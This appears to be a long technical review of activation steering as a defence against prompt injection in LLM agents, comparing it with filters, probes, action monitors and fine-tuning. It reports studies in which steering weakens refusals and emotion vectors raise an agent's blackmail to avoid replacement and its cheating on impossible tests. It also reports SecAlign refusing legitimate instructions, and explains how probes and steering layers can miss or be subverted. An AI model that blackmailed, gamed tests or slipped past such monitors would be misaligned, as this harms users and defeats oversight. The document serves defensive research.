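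A large steering vector can do damage even when it doesn't overlap with the activation it is added to. If the vector is at right angles to the activation and twice as long, their sum is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 times as long as the original activation. Models such as Llama rescale activations to a standard length before each component processes them, so the original information, including any sign that the request is harmful, is reduced to about 45% of its usual strength. Later layers also receive a combination that may never have occurred in training, so their output is hard to predict.

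### Random directions that weaken refusal

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random directions to open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from ten categories and steered both the prompt and the reply. Another model classified each reply by whether it gave harmful help, counting incoherent text as safe. People who checked 100 of the replies labelled harmful agreed with 94 of the labels.

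In the first version of the paper, random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. Across 1,000 random directions and all 100 requests, Llama-3-8B complied 17% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-7B 10%. These edits were very large, at 2 times the length of the average activation for Llama and 1.5 times for Qwen.

The February 2026 version uses smaller doses and gives a range of 1% to 13%. The averages are 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer model than the one in the first version, and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. These lower figures may be more worrying, because Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell by less than 1% at these doses. An engineer who checked a vector only on an exam like this would probably have approved it.

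Steering with meaningful directions was at least as harmful as steering with random ones. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, and 817 of them could get past its refusals. One of the most harmful features represented brand identity, which a company might reasonably use to control writing style. When the researchers applied this feature through a public steering service at the default settings and asked for a scam email, the model's output contained a promise not to write one, followed by the email.

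Overlap with the refusal direction doesn't explain these results. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine of only 0.027 with that direction. For comparison, two random directions in a model with 4,096 entries per activation typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, positive or negative. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that steering interferes with the model's nonlinear processing in a more complicated way, but they didn't identify how.

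### Overlap with more than one refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, do find that overlap matters. They used contrastive activation addition (Panickssery and colleagues) to make vectors for several behaviours, then measured how each vector changed the success rate of jailbreaks. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the rate by as much as 57% or lowered it by as much as 50%. The increase was largest for simple attacks built from fixed templates.

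The paper's abstract doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. If an attack had succeeded 20% of the time, a relative rise of 57% would take it to about 31%, while a rise of 57 points would take it to 77%. The success rate clearly rose, but the size of the increase is hard to compare with the results for random directions.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap between the steering vectors and a refusal subspace, a set of directions that all affect refusal. A vector can be at right angles to one direction in the set and still overlap with another. For example, if refusal depends on the first two of three entries, the vector (0, −0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0 with (1, 0, 0) but still weakens refusal through its negative second entry. Hawasly and Boughorbel's results also suggest that Llama has several routes to refusal. So a cosine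 near zero with the standard refusal direction doesn't show that a vector is safe.

This could explain some of the harmful features in *The Rogue Scalpel*, but probably not the random directions. Even if refusal depended on 16 directions out of 4,096, a random vector would typically have only about 6% of its length (√(16/4096)) along them. The size of the edit seems a more likely cause for random vectors. Both papers tested replies to harmful requests, not the actions of agents.

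### Emotion vectors, blackmail and cheating

The best evidence about side effects in agents comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 171 emotions. For each emotion, they had the model write short stories about a character who felt it, averaged the model's activations over those stories, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations varied on neutral text, to keep unrelated properties out of the vectors.

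The vectors affected the model's choices as well as its tone. The team asked the model to choose between pairs of tasks. Steering with "blissful" while it read a task's description increased its preference for that task, and steering with "hostile" reduced it.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes agent scenarios, including one in which the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the mail that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Across a set of scenarios like this, an early version of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised that rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

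Other emotions had less obvious effects. Turning down "nervous" increased blackmail, apparently because the model hesitated less. Moderate steering toward "anger" also increased it, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. An engineer who measured only blackmail would have seen the rate fall under strong steering and might have concluded that more anger made the agent safer.

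The researchers also gave the model coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating, and steering toward "calm" reduced it. In some of the runs where the model cheated under "desperate" steering, its reasoning was composed and methodical, with no sign of emotion. Checking an agent's reasoning for agitation would therefore miss some of the harm that a steering vector causes.

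*Emotion steering moves cheat* (2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that calm doesn't always help. In its experiment, a far smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, was on its eighth and last attempt at an impossible coding test, under threat of shutdown if it failed. Each version of the task offered a different way to fake success. The table shows the percentage of replies in which the model chose to cheat, out of 50 per entry, at the largest steering dose tested.

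| Way to fake success | No steering | Towards calm | Towards calm and confident | Away from calm and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | 26% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Copy a stored answer | 46% | 13% | 8% | 0% |
| Report success to a server | 56% | 55% | 43% | not tested |

Steering towards calm and confidence raised cheating from 26% to 44% on one task and lowered it on the other two. The increase of 18 points, or 9 replies out of 50, is close to the 15 points of scoring noise reported in the post, and an earlier run with different vectors and prompts gave 28%. On the stored-answer task, cheating fell whether the steering was towards calm and confidence or away from them, so the effect looks more like general disturbance than a change of mood.

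These figures also call for caution because Gemma only wrote what it would do and had no working tools. Two judge models agreed weakly about which replies were cheating, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. LessWrong's automatic moderation also rejected the post under a rule against work written with the help of a language model. Still, at the largest dose, adding confidence to calm doubled cheating on the first task, from 22% to 44%. At a smaller dose, calm alone raised cheating to 33%, and adding confidence made little difference. The doubling resembles Anthropic's result for "nervous", so a company that wants its assistant to sound more confident should check whether it also becomes more likely to break rules.

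### Several vectors at once

An email assistant might need one vector for its tone, one for refusing harmful requests and one for ignoring planted instructions. If two vectors a and b have length 1, and their doses are α and β, then

movement along a = α + β × cosine(a, b)

If two steering vectors have a cosine of −0.5 and each is added at a dose of 2, the activation moves only 1 unit along each vector, half of what the engineer intended. With a cosine of 0.5, it moves 3 units along each, which may be too much. Sofroniew and colleagues found positive cosines between their vectors for similar emotions and negative cosines between those for opposites such as joy and sadness.

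Vectors at right angles don't cancel or reinforce each other in this way, but the total push still grows as more are added. Four of them at a dose of 2 add up to a push of length √(4 × 2²) = 4. Vectors at right angles can also affect the same behaviour. Yap's five vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, yet all five made the agent less likely to consult the user. Removing the overlap between two vectors, as Kwon and colleagues did, stops them from cancelling or reinforcing each other, but both could still change the same behaviour.

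Evidence on combining vectors in agents is limited and mixed. For gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich got good results by blending his main direction, in a ratio of eight to one, with a second direction that separates user text from tool text. For Qwen3-30B, the main direction worked better alone. He also tested a version of CounterSteer with one more component. In development, that component cut the success rate of individual parameter attacks from 30.3% to 14.1%, but he rejected the new version after it failed on fresh cases.

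### What CounterSteer costs when the agent has to think about an email

Because CounterSteer edits only tool results, Russinovich put exam questions inside tool results to measure its effect on gpt-oss-20b's reasoning.

| Test | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| School-level maths (GSM8K) | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 81.0% | 70.2% |
| Following written instructions (IFEval) | 67.2% | 52.0% |

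The 15.2-point loss in instruction following is partly intended, because the defence is designed to weaken instructions that arrive through tools. But ordinary emails often contain legitimate instructions, such as a request to reply by Friday with a purchase order number, and the user may want the assistant to follow them or at least report them accurately.

The loss of 10.8 points on multiple choice is harder to justify. The score didn't fall when the right answer was listed first, but it fell by about 9 to 12 points when the right answer was in any later position. In some failures, the model chose the wrong option from among the later ones. In others, it kept repeating the question until it ran out of tokens. An assistant comparing five suppliers' quotes might similarly favour the first.

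Steering also made summaries slightly worse. A judge model compared new summaries with the originals and often rated them not equivalent even without any defence, because the wording had changed. Steering lowered the share rated equivalent by another 7 to 9 points. Russinovich read some of the summaries and confirmed that facts were missing.

Much of the loss in usefulness seems to come from the size of the steering edit. In an early set of AgentDojo runs, CounterSteer's direction reduced ordinary task completion by 14.5 points, while two random directions of the same size reduced it by 21.8 and 27.3. Those runs had a short token limit, and the differences between the directions could be due to chance. But if a random direction reduces task completion as much as a fitted one, looking for a better direction may not help much.

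### When an agent refuses ordinary work

A refusal vector can make an agent refuse harmless requests, as the fixed vector did in chat. Even a small rate of false refusals matters when a task has many steps. If the agent wrongly refuses each step with probability p, and one refusal ends the task, then

chance of finishing n steps = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent wrongly refuses 2% of steps, it finishes only about 55% of its 30-step tasks. This calculation assumes that the refusals are independent and that the agent never retries, so the real completion rate could be higher. But a false refusal rate that is acceptable in chat could make an agent frustrating to use.

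CounterSteer mostly avoids this problem, perhaps because it makes the model less likely to obey retrieved text, not more likely to refuse. In the held-out test with the highest rate of new failures to act, the steered gpt-oss-20b did nothing in 3 of 52 cases where the unsteered model always acted. Russinovich read all three and found no refusals of the user's task. In two of them, the model was still planning to act but was stuck in a loop. Of eight ordinary AgentDojo tasks that steering broke, only one failed because steering suppressed an action. By contrast, the refusal vector in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* made two of three agents refuse harmless tasks more often.

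### Gates, projections, smaller doses and repeated tests

A gate limits the damage by leaving steering off when the agent doesn't need it. Some evidence for this comes from Yang and colleagues, whose agents did better work when steering strength rose and fell with the estimated chance that the agent would overstep than when it was constant.

A gate doesn't always keep an agent useful. Russinovich rebuilt AGRI, a defence in which a probe decides when to insert a written warning into the model's reasoning. Qwen3-30B completed as many ordinary tasks with AGRI as without it, but gpt-oss-20b completed only 78.0% as many. The warnings led it to reread so much material that its context grew about tenfold. AGRI inserts text rather than steering, but a gated steering vector would also do harm whenever its gate opened at the wrong time.

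AlphaSteer uses null-space constraints to leave benign activations almost unchanged, and this worked well in chat. The evidence from agents is much weaker. Russinovich reports only that AlphaSteer performed worse than a fixed vector in a pilot for CounterSteer. AlphaSteer also doesn't stop a friendliness vector from weakening refusals, since it only protects harmless requests from a refusal vector. An engineer could remove the friendliness vector's overlap with known refusal directions, but the harmful features in *The Rogue Scalpel* had almost no such overlap.

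Lowering the dose to reduce damage can quickly remove the protection, as Russinovich's tests on gpt-oss-20b show. On 52 web-page cases, reducing the dose by a fifth raised the success rate of parameter manipulation from 9.6% to 59.6%. At a much smaller dose, attacks succeeded more often than with no steering (92.3% against 80.8%). No dose that clearly reduced attacks on AgentDojo kept more than 95% of the agent's ordinary performance. The useful range may be narrow, and an engineer who lowers the dose to recover some usefulness needs to measure the protection again.

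Developers can test safety after every steering change without knowing why a vector does harm. In agents, tests on fresh cases have already caught one bad change, the version of CounterSteer with the extra component. But the tests have to be broad. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, even the most harmful feature got past refusals on only 35 of the 100 requests, and success in one category poorly predicted success in another. If a vector breaks refusal on 5 of 100 requests, a test of 10 chosen at random will miss the problem about 58% of the time. For the email assistant, changing the tone would mean rerunning all the harmful requests, the planted instructions and the ordinary tasks, with every other vector switched on as it would be in use.

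## How steering compares with filters, monitors and training

Whether steering is worth using depends on how well the alternatives do against the same attacks. Russinovich tested CounterSteer and several other defences on the same 180 AgentDojo cases, with the same limit on how much each model could write. His comparison covers only planted instructions, so it doesn't rank the defences on refusing harmful requests or staying within authorised scope.

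### The same attacks on gpt-oss-20b

Three of the defences are classifiers: PromptGuard-2 (from Meta), PIGuard, and a detector built on DeBERTa, a small language model. They scan each tool result and delete the message if it looks like an attack. The fourth defence is AGRI, the probe-triggered written warning.

| Defence | Compromise rate | Benign utility, relative to no defence | User's task completed during an attack |
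|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 55.1% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 31.1% |
| DeBERTa filter | 3.4% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 10.6% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 78.0% | not reported |

(CounterSteer's figures were 7.9% and 94.4% in its main test. Russinovich ran the model again for this comparison, and its output varies between runs even at the same settings.)

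PIGuard and the DeBERTa filter stop more attacks than steering, but only by deleting much of what the agent needs to read. PIGuard deleted 56% of the harmless tool messages, and the DeBERTa filter deleted 61%. PromptGuard-2 deleted none of 178 harmless messages, but when it catches the supplier's email, it removes the whole message, including the facts the user wanted in the summary. Steering leaves the text in place, which is why the steered agent finished more of its users' tasks during attacks than the undefended agent did.

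AGRI comes closest to steering. It cut the compromise rate by about 85% from the 41.5% measured in its undefended comparison run, while steering achieved an 81% reduction.

The comparison is limited because all three filters screen text before the model reads it, and none checks the agent's reply or tool calls. The filters also deleted whole messages, and removing only the suspicious sentence might do less harm.

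The other limit is that Russinovich, who invented the steering method, ran the tests and wrote his own version of AGRI. Dong and colleagues, who designed AGRI, tested it on the same model with a different selection of attacks. Protection was similar, with attack success falling from 44.0% to 7.0%. But ordinary task completion fell only from 70.6% to 66.8%, so AGRI kept about 95% of the model's usefulness, compared with 78% in Russinovich's tests. If the 95% figure held in his tests, AGRI would beat steering on both protection and usefulness. The tests differ in too many ways to show which figure an operator should expect.

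Steering and AGRI are also close on Qwen3-30B. Steering left a compromise rate of 7.2% and kept 94.1% of normal utility, while AGRI left a rate of 10.0% with no loss of utility. PIGuard again cut the compromise rate to nearly zero (0.6%) but kept only 62.7% of utility.

### Why PIGuard does best on the weakest model

The ranking reverses on Llama-3.1-8B. PIGuard lowered the model's compromise rate from 10.0% to 0.6% and kept 92.3% of its utility, while steering lowered the rate to 5.0% and kept all of the utility.

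PIGuard appears to reduce Llama's usefulness only slightly here because Llama completed just 13 to 15 of the 56 ordinary tasks even without a defence. Deleting a harmless message can't spoil a task the agent was going to fail anyway, and a utility of 92.3% corresponds to losing one task out of 13. The undefended gpt-oss-20b completed 98.1% of its tasks, so nearly every wrongly deleted message could have turned a success into a failure.

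GLM-4.5-Air, one of the more capable models in the comparison, fits this explanation. PIGuard stopped every attack on it but deleted 235 of 352 harmless tool messages, and the model kept only 57.8% of its utility. Filters that delete too much should therefore reduce utility more as agents improve. That favours steering, although better agents also resist more attacks unaided, so they have less to gain from steering.

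### Results against an adaptive attacker

Russinovich also ran AutoDojo, the automated attacker, against the rival defences. The table gives its success rate after six rounds of rewriting.

| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| AGRI | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| PIGuard | 16.6% | 36.0% |
| DeBERTa filter | 14.6% | not tested |
| PromptGuard-2 | 52.7% | 67.0% |

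PromptGuard-2, the only filter with no measured downside on harmless text, gives little protection here. The other four defences are within a few points of each other on gpt-oss-20b, but steering is clearly ahead on Qwen3-30B.

AGRI's result on Qwen3-30B was weaker because, in many of the failures, the model carried out the attack even though the probe had detected it and the software had added the warning. A warning works only if the model acts on what it has written, and models differ in how reliably they do so.

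### Written reminders

The simplest alternative is a sentence telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. Russinovich tested three defences of this kind on gpt-oss-20b. Compromise rates with these defences were 27.3% to 42.0%, and the model kept 88% to 93% of its utility. Steering protected the agent much better with a similar loss of utility.

The gap may be smaller on newer models. In tests by Dong and colleagues, adding a reminder to every tool result cut the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to 0.1%, while ordinary task completion fell from 92.4% to 89.0%. The same reminder was less effective on the older Qwen3-8B, where 18.2% of attacks still succeeded. On Gemma-4-31B, a warning in the system prompt cut the attack success rate from 6.9% to zero with no loss of utility.

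Steering also nearly eliminated attacks on Gemma-4-31B, but Russinovich ran no other defence on that model, so we don't know whether steering adds anything there beyond what a one-sentence reminder in the prompt would achieve. A reminder may be less effective against an attacker who can adapt, since AutoDojo still succeeded 47.3% of the time against one on gpt-oss-20b. An operator should try the reminder first, because it takes minutes to test and works with closed models.

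### Fine-tuning with SecAlign

SecAlign trains a model to prefer replies that ignore planted instructions. Russinovich trained gpt-oss-20b this way on 8,640 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, drawn from the same collection of samples he used to fit the steering vector.

One comparison of steering and SecAlign on AgentDojo used an older limit of 768 tokens per turn, which cuts some attacks short, so its results don't belong in the first table. Out of 180 cases, 62 attacks succeeded without a defence, 12 with steering and 9 with SecAlign. Steering and SecAlign gave different outcomes in only seven cases, too few to establish that either is better.

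SecAlign has a clearer advantage against parameter manipulation. The automated search for effective wordings beat steering on 13 of 18 samples and SecAlign on one. SecAlign was trained on these families of wording, so it might do less well on unfamiliar ones. But that training alone doesn't explain why steering did so much worse, because the data for the steering vector came from the same families.

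Training can also reduce usefulness. With the short token limit, SecAlign kept 98.2% of the original model's utility. With 4,096 tokens per turn, it kept 90.4%, about the same as steering in the first table. The higher limit fixed nearly all the original model's failures but only about half of SecAlign's. In two of the six tasks it still failed, SecAlign refused to follow legitimate instructions in tool results. Steering does similar harm when it weakens a supplier's request for a purchase order number.

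On this evidence, fine-tuning looks at least as good as steering for a developer who already trains the model, and better when payment or address details matter most. But the changed weights apply to every request, and an operator can't switch fine-tuning off as easily as a steering vector.

### Checks on the agent's actions

Russinovich tested a filter that removes most of the agent's tools before it starts, but not an output filter or a monitor that reads the agent's tool calls. The tool filter stopped all 176 attacks on gpt-oss-20b but left only 10.9% of the model's utility. A monitor that holds one suspicious call at a time should reduce utility much less, so we can't infer much about monitoring from this result.

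A defence that checks actions can do well on the same benchmark. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests whether the agent would still take an action if the retrieved text contained no instructions. Suppose the email assistant reads the six emails and proposes to forward the invoice. AgentSentry pauses before the scaffold runs the call and restores the agent's state from just after it fetched the mail. It then replays the decision under four conditions, varying the user's request and the retrieved text, without letting any replayed call take effect.

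The most informative replay keeps the user's request and replaces the emails with a cleaned version. If the assistant no longer proposes to forward the invoice, the proposal probably came from the emails. AgentSentry then removes the instruction from the supplier's message, keeps the facts, and has the assistant continue. It also compares results over several neighbouring steps, because a planted instruction may influence the assistant gradually.

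No attack succeeded against AgentSentry in tests on three closed models with three families of attack. The agents completed the user's task in 76.1% of attacked cases on average, and AgentSentry raised false alarms on between 2.06% and 5.15% of harmless runs. These figures don't show that AgentSentry works better than steering, because the steering results come from different models and attacks. Steering also wasn't possible in this setting, since the defender had no access to the models' activations.

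Other kinds of monitor have had mixed results. When Zhu and colleagues added a second model as a judge, the hijack rate on Qwen3-14B rose from 81.9% to 83.9%. Their probes did far better, catching between 86% and 100% of hijacked runs, depending on the model, with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. But Zhu and colleagues measured this on recorded runs and didn't compare the probes with steering.

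A fair comparison of steering and monitoring would test each on the same agent, under the same attacks, and count the harmful actions the agent completes. It would also have to count the interruptions monitoring causes and the errors steering introduces, since both make the agent less useful.

### What each defence needs and leaves behind

The methods differ in more than protection and utility. The table lists what each one requires from an operator and what the operator gets in return.

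| Defence | Access to the model | Work for each new model | Running cost | Record of attempts | Can stop a chosen call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Read and edit activations | Fit a vector, choose layers and a dose, retest | Almost none | None | No |
| Probe with a written warning | Read activations, add text to the reasoning | Train a probe, retest | Extra text, and sometimes much rereading | The probe's alarms | No |
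| Input filter | None | Retest | A second, usually small, model | The messages it flags | No |
| Action monitor | None, if it reads only text | Retest | At least one more model call per check | The calls it flags | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Change the weights | Train and retest | None | None | No |

Steering's main practical advantage is speed. On gpt-oss-20b, the median prefill took 0.181 seconds with steering and 0.182 without. Russinovich timed only 21 episodes, and times varied between episodes by about a third of the median, so a small delay could have gone unnoticed. The model generated text at the same speed and used the same peak memory with or without steering, and the vectors take up about 15 kilobytes. AgentSentry has to replay the agent's decision several times after a tool result, which requires extra calls to a large model.

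Steering requires fitting and testing a vector for each model before deployment. For Llama-3.1-8B, recording activations and fitting the vector took about 2.3 hours, including time spent fixing a bug, and the whole procedure took 8.6 hours. Testing takes longer on larger models, and the AgentDojo run for GLM-4.5-Air took 12.2 hours. Finding a good setting can take much longer the first time. For gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich tried at least 16 directions, 16 doses and 20 variants of the method. An operator can move a text filter to a new model without any fitting, but still needs to measure how well the agent performs when the filter removes something.

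When a monitor wrongly flags an email, the user sees the alert and can approve the email. But nothing alerts the user when steering makes the assistant drop a fact from a summary. Steering also can't stop a tool call that the assistant has already written.

An operator could keep a record of suspected attacks by running a filter beside the steered agent and having it log the messages it flags instead of deleting them. PromptGuard-2 would suit this because it flagged no harmless messages in the gpt-oss-20b test, so its log would be mostly accurate. The log would be incomplete, because the filter stopped only 49 of the 85 attacks that succeeded without a defence. PIGuard would flag more than half of the ordinary mail, so operators would soon stop reading its log.

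### Combining steering with a monitor

Using both defences makes sense because steering can prevent most attacks cheaply and a monitor can stop some of the rest. How much the monitor adds depends on whether it catches the particular attacks that steering misses:

attacks that succeed = share that gets past steering × share of those that the monitor misses

Suppose steering lets 9% of attacks through, as it did on gpt-oss-20b, and a monitor used alone misses 20%. Of 1,000 attacks, 90 get past steering. If the two fail independently, the monitor misses a fifth of those 90, and 18 attacks succeed, or 1.8%. But the monitor's 200 misses could include all 90 of the attacks that steering missed. The combined rate would then be 9%, and the monitor would have added nothing. (At the other extreme, the monitor catches all 90 and no attack succeeds.)

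Existing results suggest that defences often fail on the same cases. Steering failed on 12 of the AgentDojo cases and SecAlign failed on 9, with 7 cases in common. If the failures were independent, we would expect fewer than one case in common. If an operator could combine the two defences and each still blocked every attack it blocks alone, about 4% of attacks would succeed, compared with about 0.3% under independence.

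Filters have the same problem. In AutoDojo's banking tests, PIGuard let through as many attacks as steering did (45.8%), and the DeBERTa filter let through 37.5%. When what the user pays depends on a document, the attacker doesn't need to write anything that looks like an instruction, so there is little for a classifier to detect or for steering to weaken.

A monitor that compares each action with the user's request might catch some of these attacks, but it could also treat whatever the document said as authorised by the user. A rule requiring the user to approve every new payee would fail in different circumstances, because it doesn't depend on an assessment of the document. Russinovich recommends pairing steering with a system such as ROPE, which accepts a value in a sensitive field only if it came from the user or from a source the user named. He didn't test this combination, which would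 probably stop the supplier's email from redirecting an invoice but wouldn't catch a false amount in a bill that the user had told the assistant to pay.

Using steering and a monitor together also loses more ordinary tasks than using either alone. If a steered agent still completes 90.6% of the ordinary tasks it would otherwise have completed, and a monitor wrongly stops 5% of those, about 86% remain. Letting users approve stopped actions recovers some of the lost tasks.

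Steering might also make attacks harder to detect by monitoring a model's reasoning. In one small test, the undefended gpt-oss-20b quoted the planted instruction in its reasoning in 7 of 24 runs, and the steered model never did. This is good for safety, but a monitor that looks for such quotations would detect fewer attempted attacks, so a lack of alerts would be weaker evidence that nobody was attacking.

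### Steering and probes on the same activations

A probe has a more direct problem, because steering changes the numbers it reads. If a linear probe has weights w and steering subtracts a dose of the direction d, then

new score = old score − dose × (w·d)

Steering can make a probe miss an attack it would otherwise catch. In a two-dimensional example, the probe has weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and the steering direction is d = (1, 0), so w·d = 0.6. An attack with activations (4, 1) scores 3.2 and an ordinary email with activations (1, 1) scores 1.4, so a threshold of 2.3 separates them. Steering with a dose of 2 subtracts 2d from the activations, which lowers both scores by 1.2. The attack now scores 2.0, which is below the threshold, so it no longer sets off the alarm.

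Moving the threshold to 1.1 fixes this version of the problem, because the two scores are still 1.8 apart. But CounterSteer also rescales each activation, which changes some scores more than others, and later layers process the result in ways that a single threshold can't correct. Steering is also meant to make a planted instruction seem more like ordinary data to the model. If it succeeds, the scores for attacks and harmless emails may end up closer together, and no threshold would separate them well.

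Whether this happens depends on what the probe detects. Dong and colleagues asked models to choose between paired statements about what they were reading, then checked which answers best tracked the probe's scores. For Qwen3-8B, the best match out of 128 statements was that a tool output contained a directive about how the model should respond. Steering might weaken that signal, since it aims to stop the model treating retrieved text as a directive. For gpt-oss-20b, the best match was that a tool result appeared to contain malicious instructions. A model might still recognise such instructions even after steering had removed its tendency to obey them. These matches are only a rough guide, scoring 0.61 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

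Probes may survive, because Russinovich's two detection-only directions suggest that information useful for detection can lie in directions other than the one steering needs. A probe that relied on such information might lose little accuracy.

None of these studies tested probes and steering together. Russinovich compared AGRI with CounterSteer as alternatives, and Dong and Zhu's teams trained their probes on agents without steering. On gpt-oss-20b, the two methods would overlap considerably, because AGRI's probe reads layer 20 and CounterSteer edits layers 12, 16 and 20. The probe reads a token at the start of the agent's turn, which CounterSteer doesn't edit, but that token takes in information from the altered tool results through attention. On Qwen3-30B, the probe reads layer 12 and steering begins at layer 8, so only one of the three edits would affect the probe.

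An engineer could avoid the overlap by placing the probe before the first steered layer, because an edit can't affect earlier layers. This would suit Qwen3.5-9B, where Dong and colleagues found the strongest signal at layer 2 of 32, but not every model has a clear signal so early. The engineer could also probe a small unsteered model that reads the transcript, which takes extra compute, or retrain the probe on steered runs. In each case, the engineer would need to measure the probe's detection rate and false alarms with steering on, including on the attacks that steering fails to stop, which the probe is meant to catch.

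## What a high-stakes system would need before relying on steering

Some attacks will succeed even with both steering and a monitor, and how much this matters depends on what the agent can do. For an email assistant that only writes summaries, stopping most attacks is a large improvement. If the assistant can also pay invoices, one redirected payment might cost more than the assistant saves in a year.

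*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a different safety technique, but its standard of reliability also suits steering. A developer would have to show that the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, that this fraction won't rise during deployment, and that mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome. For a steered agent, this means measuring how often steering fails, making sure it keeps working, and limiting the damage from each failure.

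### No failures in 141 episodes

In CounterSteer's best result, on gpt-oss-20b, no attack succeeded in 141 AgentDojo episodes in which the user had not given retrieved text authority over the assistant. Russinovich reports a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.7% for the failure rate, so the true rate may not be zero.

A defence that sometimes fails can still get through a test without a failure. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, then

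chance of no failures in n attacks = (1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 141 attacks is 24%. At 2.7% it is only about 2%, so much higher rates are hard to square with the result. Russinovich uses the Wilson interval, which has a simple upper limit when there are no failures:

upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

The constant is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. With n = 141, the limit is about 2.7%, or up to 27 expected failures in 1,000 similar episodes under attack.

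Only 55 of those 141 attacks succeeded against the undefended model. Steering stopped all 55, which gives an upper limit of 6.5% on its failure rate against attacks that would otherwise work.

In a fresh test on Gemma-4-31B, parameter manipulation succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. That rate of 3.8% met Russinovich's 5% target, but the two failures widened the interval considerably, raising its upper limit to 13.0%. Both failures involved the same unfamiliar wording, so an attacker who found it could use it again.

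### Twenty attacks or a thousand

The chance of at least one failure in k independent attacks is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Failure rate per attacked episode | 20 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | almost certain |
| 2.7% | 42% | 94% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

The top row roughly matches Llama-3.1-8B's result on AgentDojo with steering. Real attacks aren't independent, though. Sending the same email again may produce the same result, but an attacker who learns from each attempt can succeed more often than the table suggests.

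To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 attacks without a failure, an agent needs a failure rate of about 0.001% per attack. Showing this by testing alone would take about 380,000 attacked episodes without a failure, far more than the 629 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo. An operator therefore has to limit the damage a failure can do, for example by capping payments or requiring approval for every new payee.

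### When the steering layer stops working

These calculations assume that the software applies the right edit to the right text. If it doesn't, the operator may not notice, because the assistant still writes fluent replies and the error triggers no alert.

A fixed test input can reveal several faults. Suppose the direction towards obeying planted instructions is (1, 0), and a stored tool result produces the activation (3, 4), which has length 5. The correct edit subtracts 3 from the first entry to give (0, 4), then rescales that to length 5, giving (0, 5).

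| State of the steering layer | Activation after the edit |
|---|---|
| Working correctly | (0, 5) |
| Vector not loaded | (3, 4) |
| Half the intended dose | (1.8, 4.7) |
| Sign reversed | (4.2, 2.8) |

The serving software can run this check at every steered layer at startup and at intervals afterwards. If the check fails, the scaffold should hold all tool calls.

A reversed sign is worse than having no defence, because it makes the model obey more planted instructions, as in Russinovich's causal test. Someone with access could reverse the sign deliberately, or by accident because CounterSteer's vector points towards obeying while many other steering vectors point towards the safe behaviour. The effective dose can also change while the dose setting stays the same, because CounterSteer multiplies the setting by a scale that belongs to a particular fit, and the scale from another fit could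 be loaded instead. The operator should keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the vector, scale, layers and sign, and require a second person to approve any change. Anyone who can edit the dose shouldn't be able to edit the expected test results.

The fixed input won't show whether the software has tagged every tool result. A new email connector might paste messages into the user's turn, which CounterSteer doesn't edit. Long-running agents also summarise their earlier work to save space, and a planted instruction could survive in a summary that the software treats as the model's own text. Russinovich tried attacks that pass through the model's own text, but none of the 18 worked across turns even without a defence, so he considers the question open.

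To find missing tags, an engineer can put a unique harmless phrase in every test email, file and web page, then search for it in the model's full input, including any summaries. Every copy should fall inside a marked span. Once the system is deployed, the software can compare the number of tokens it edited with the number the tools returned.

A model update is harder to check for. Retraining a model, or compressing it by storing its weights less precisely, changes its activations. The vector could then stop controlling the behaviour even if the arithmetic in the table is still right. Russinovich found a related weakness. When he made the activations of instruction tokens 25% longer, the same push turned them less, and parameter manipulation began to work again. Attackers probably can't exploit this through wording, because changes in wording lengthened the activations by about 1% at most,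 but an update might change them more.

The operator needs to tie each vector to a fingerprint of the model weights, so that the software loads it only with those weights. After an update, an engineer can refit the vector and compare it with the old one. On gpt-oss-20b, refitting on the same weights gave a cosine similarity of 0.974 to 0.977, so a much lower figure after an update would be a warning. This comparison would be of little use for GLM-4.5-Air, where vectors from separate parts of the data agreed poorly even without an update. For either model, the engineer must still retest whether adding and subtracting the vector changes obedience.

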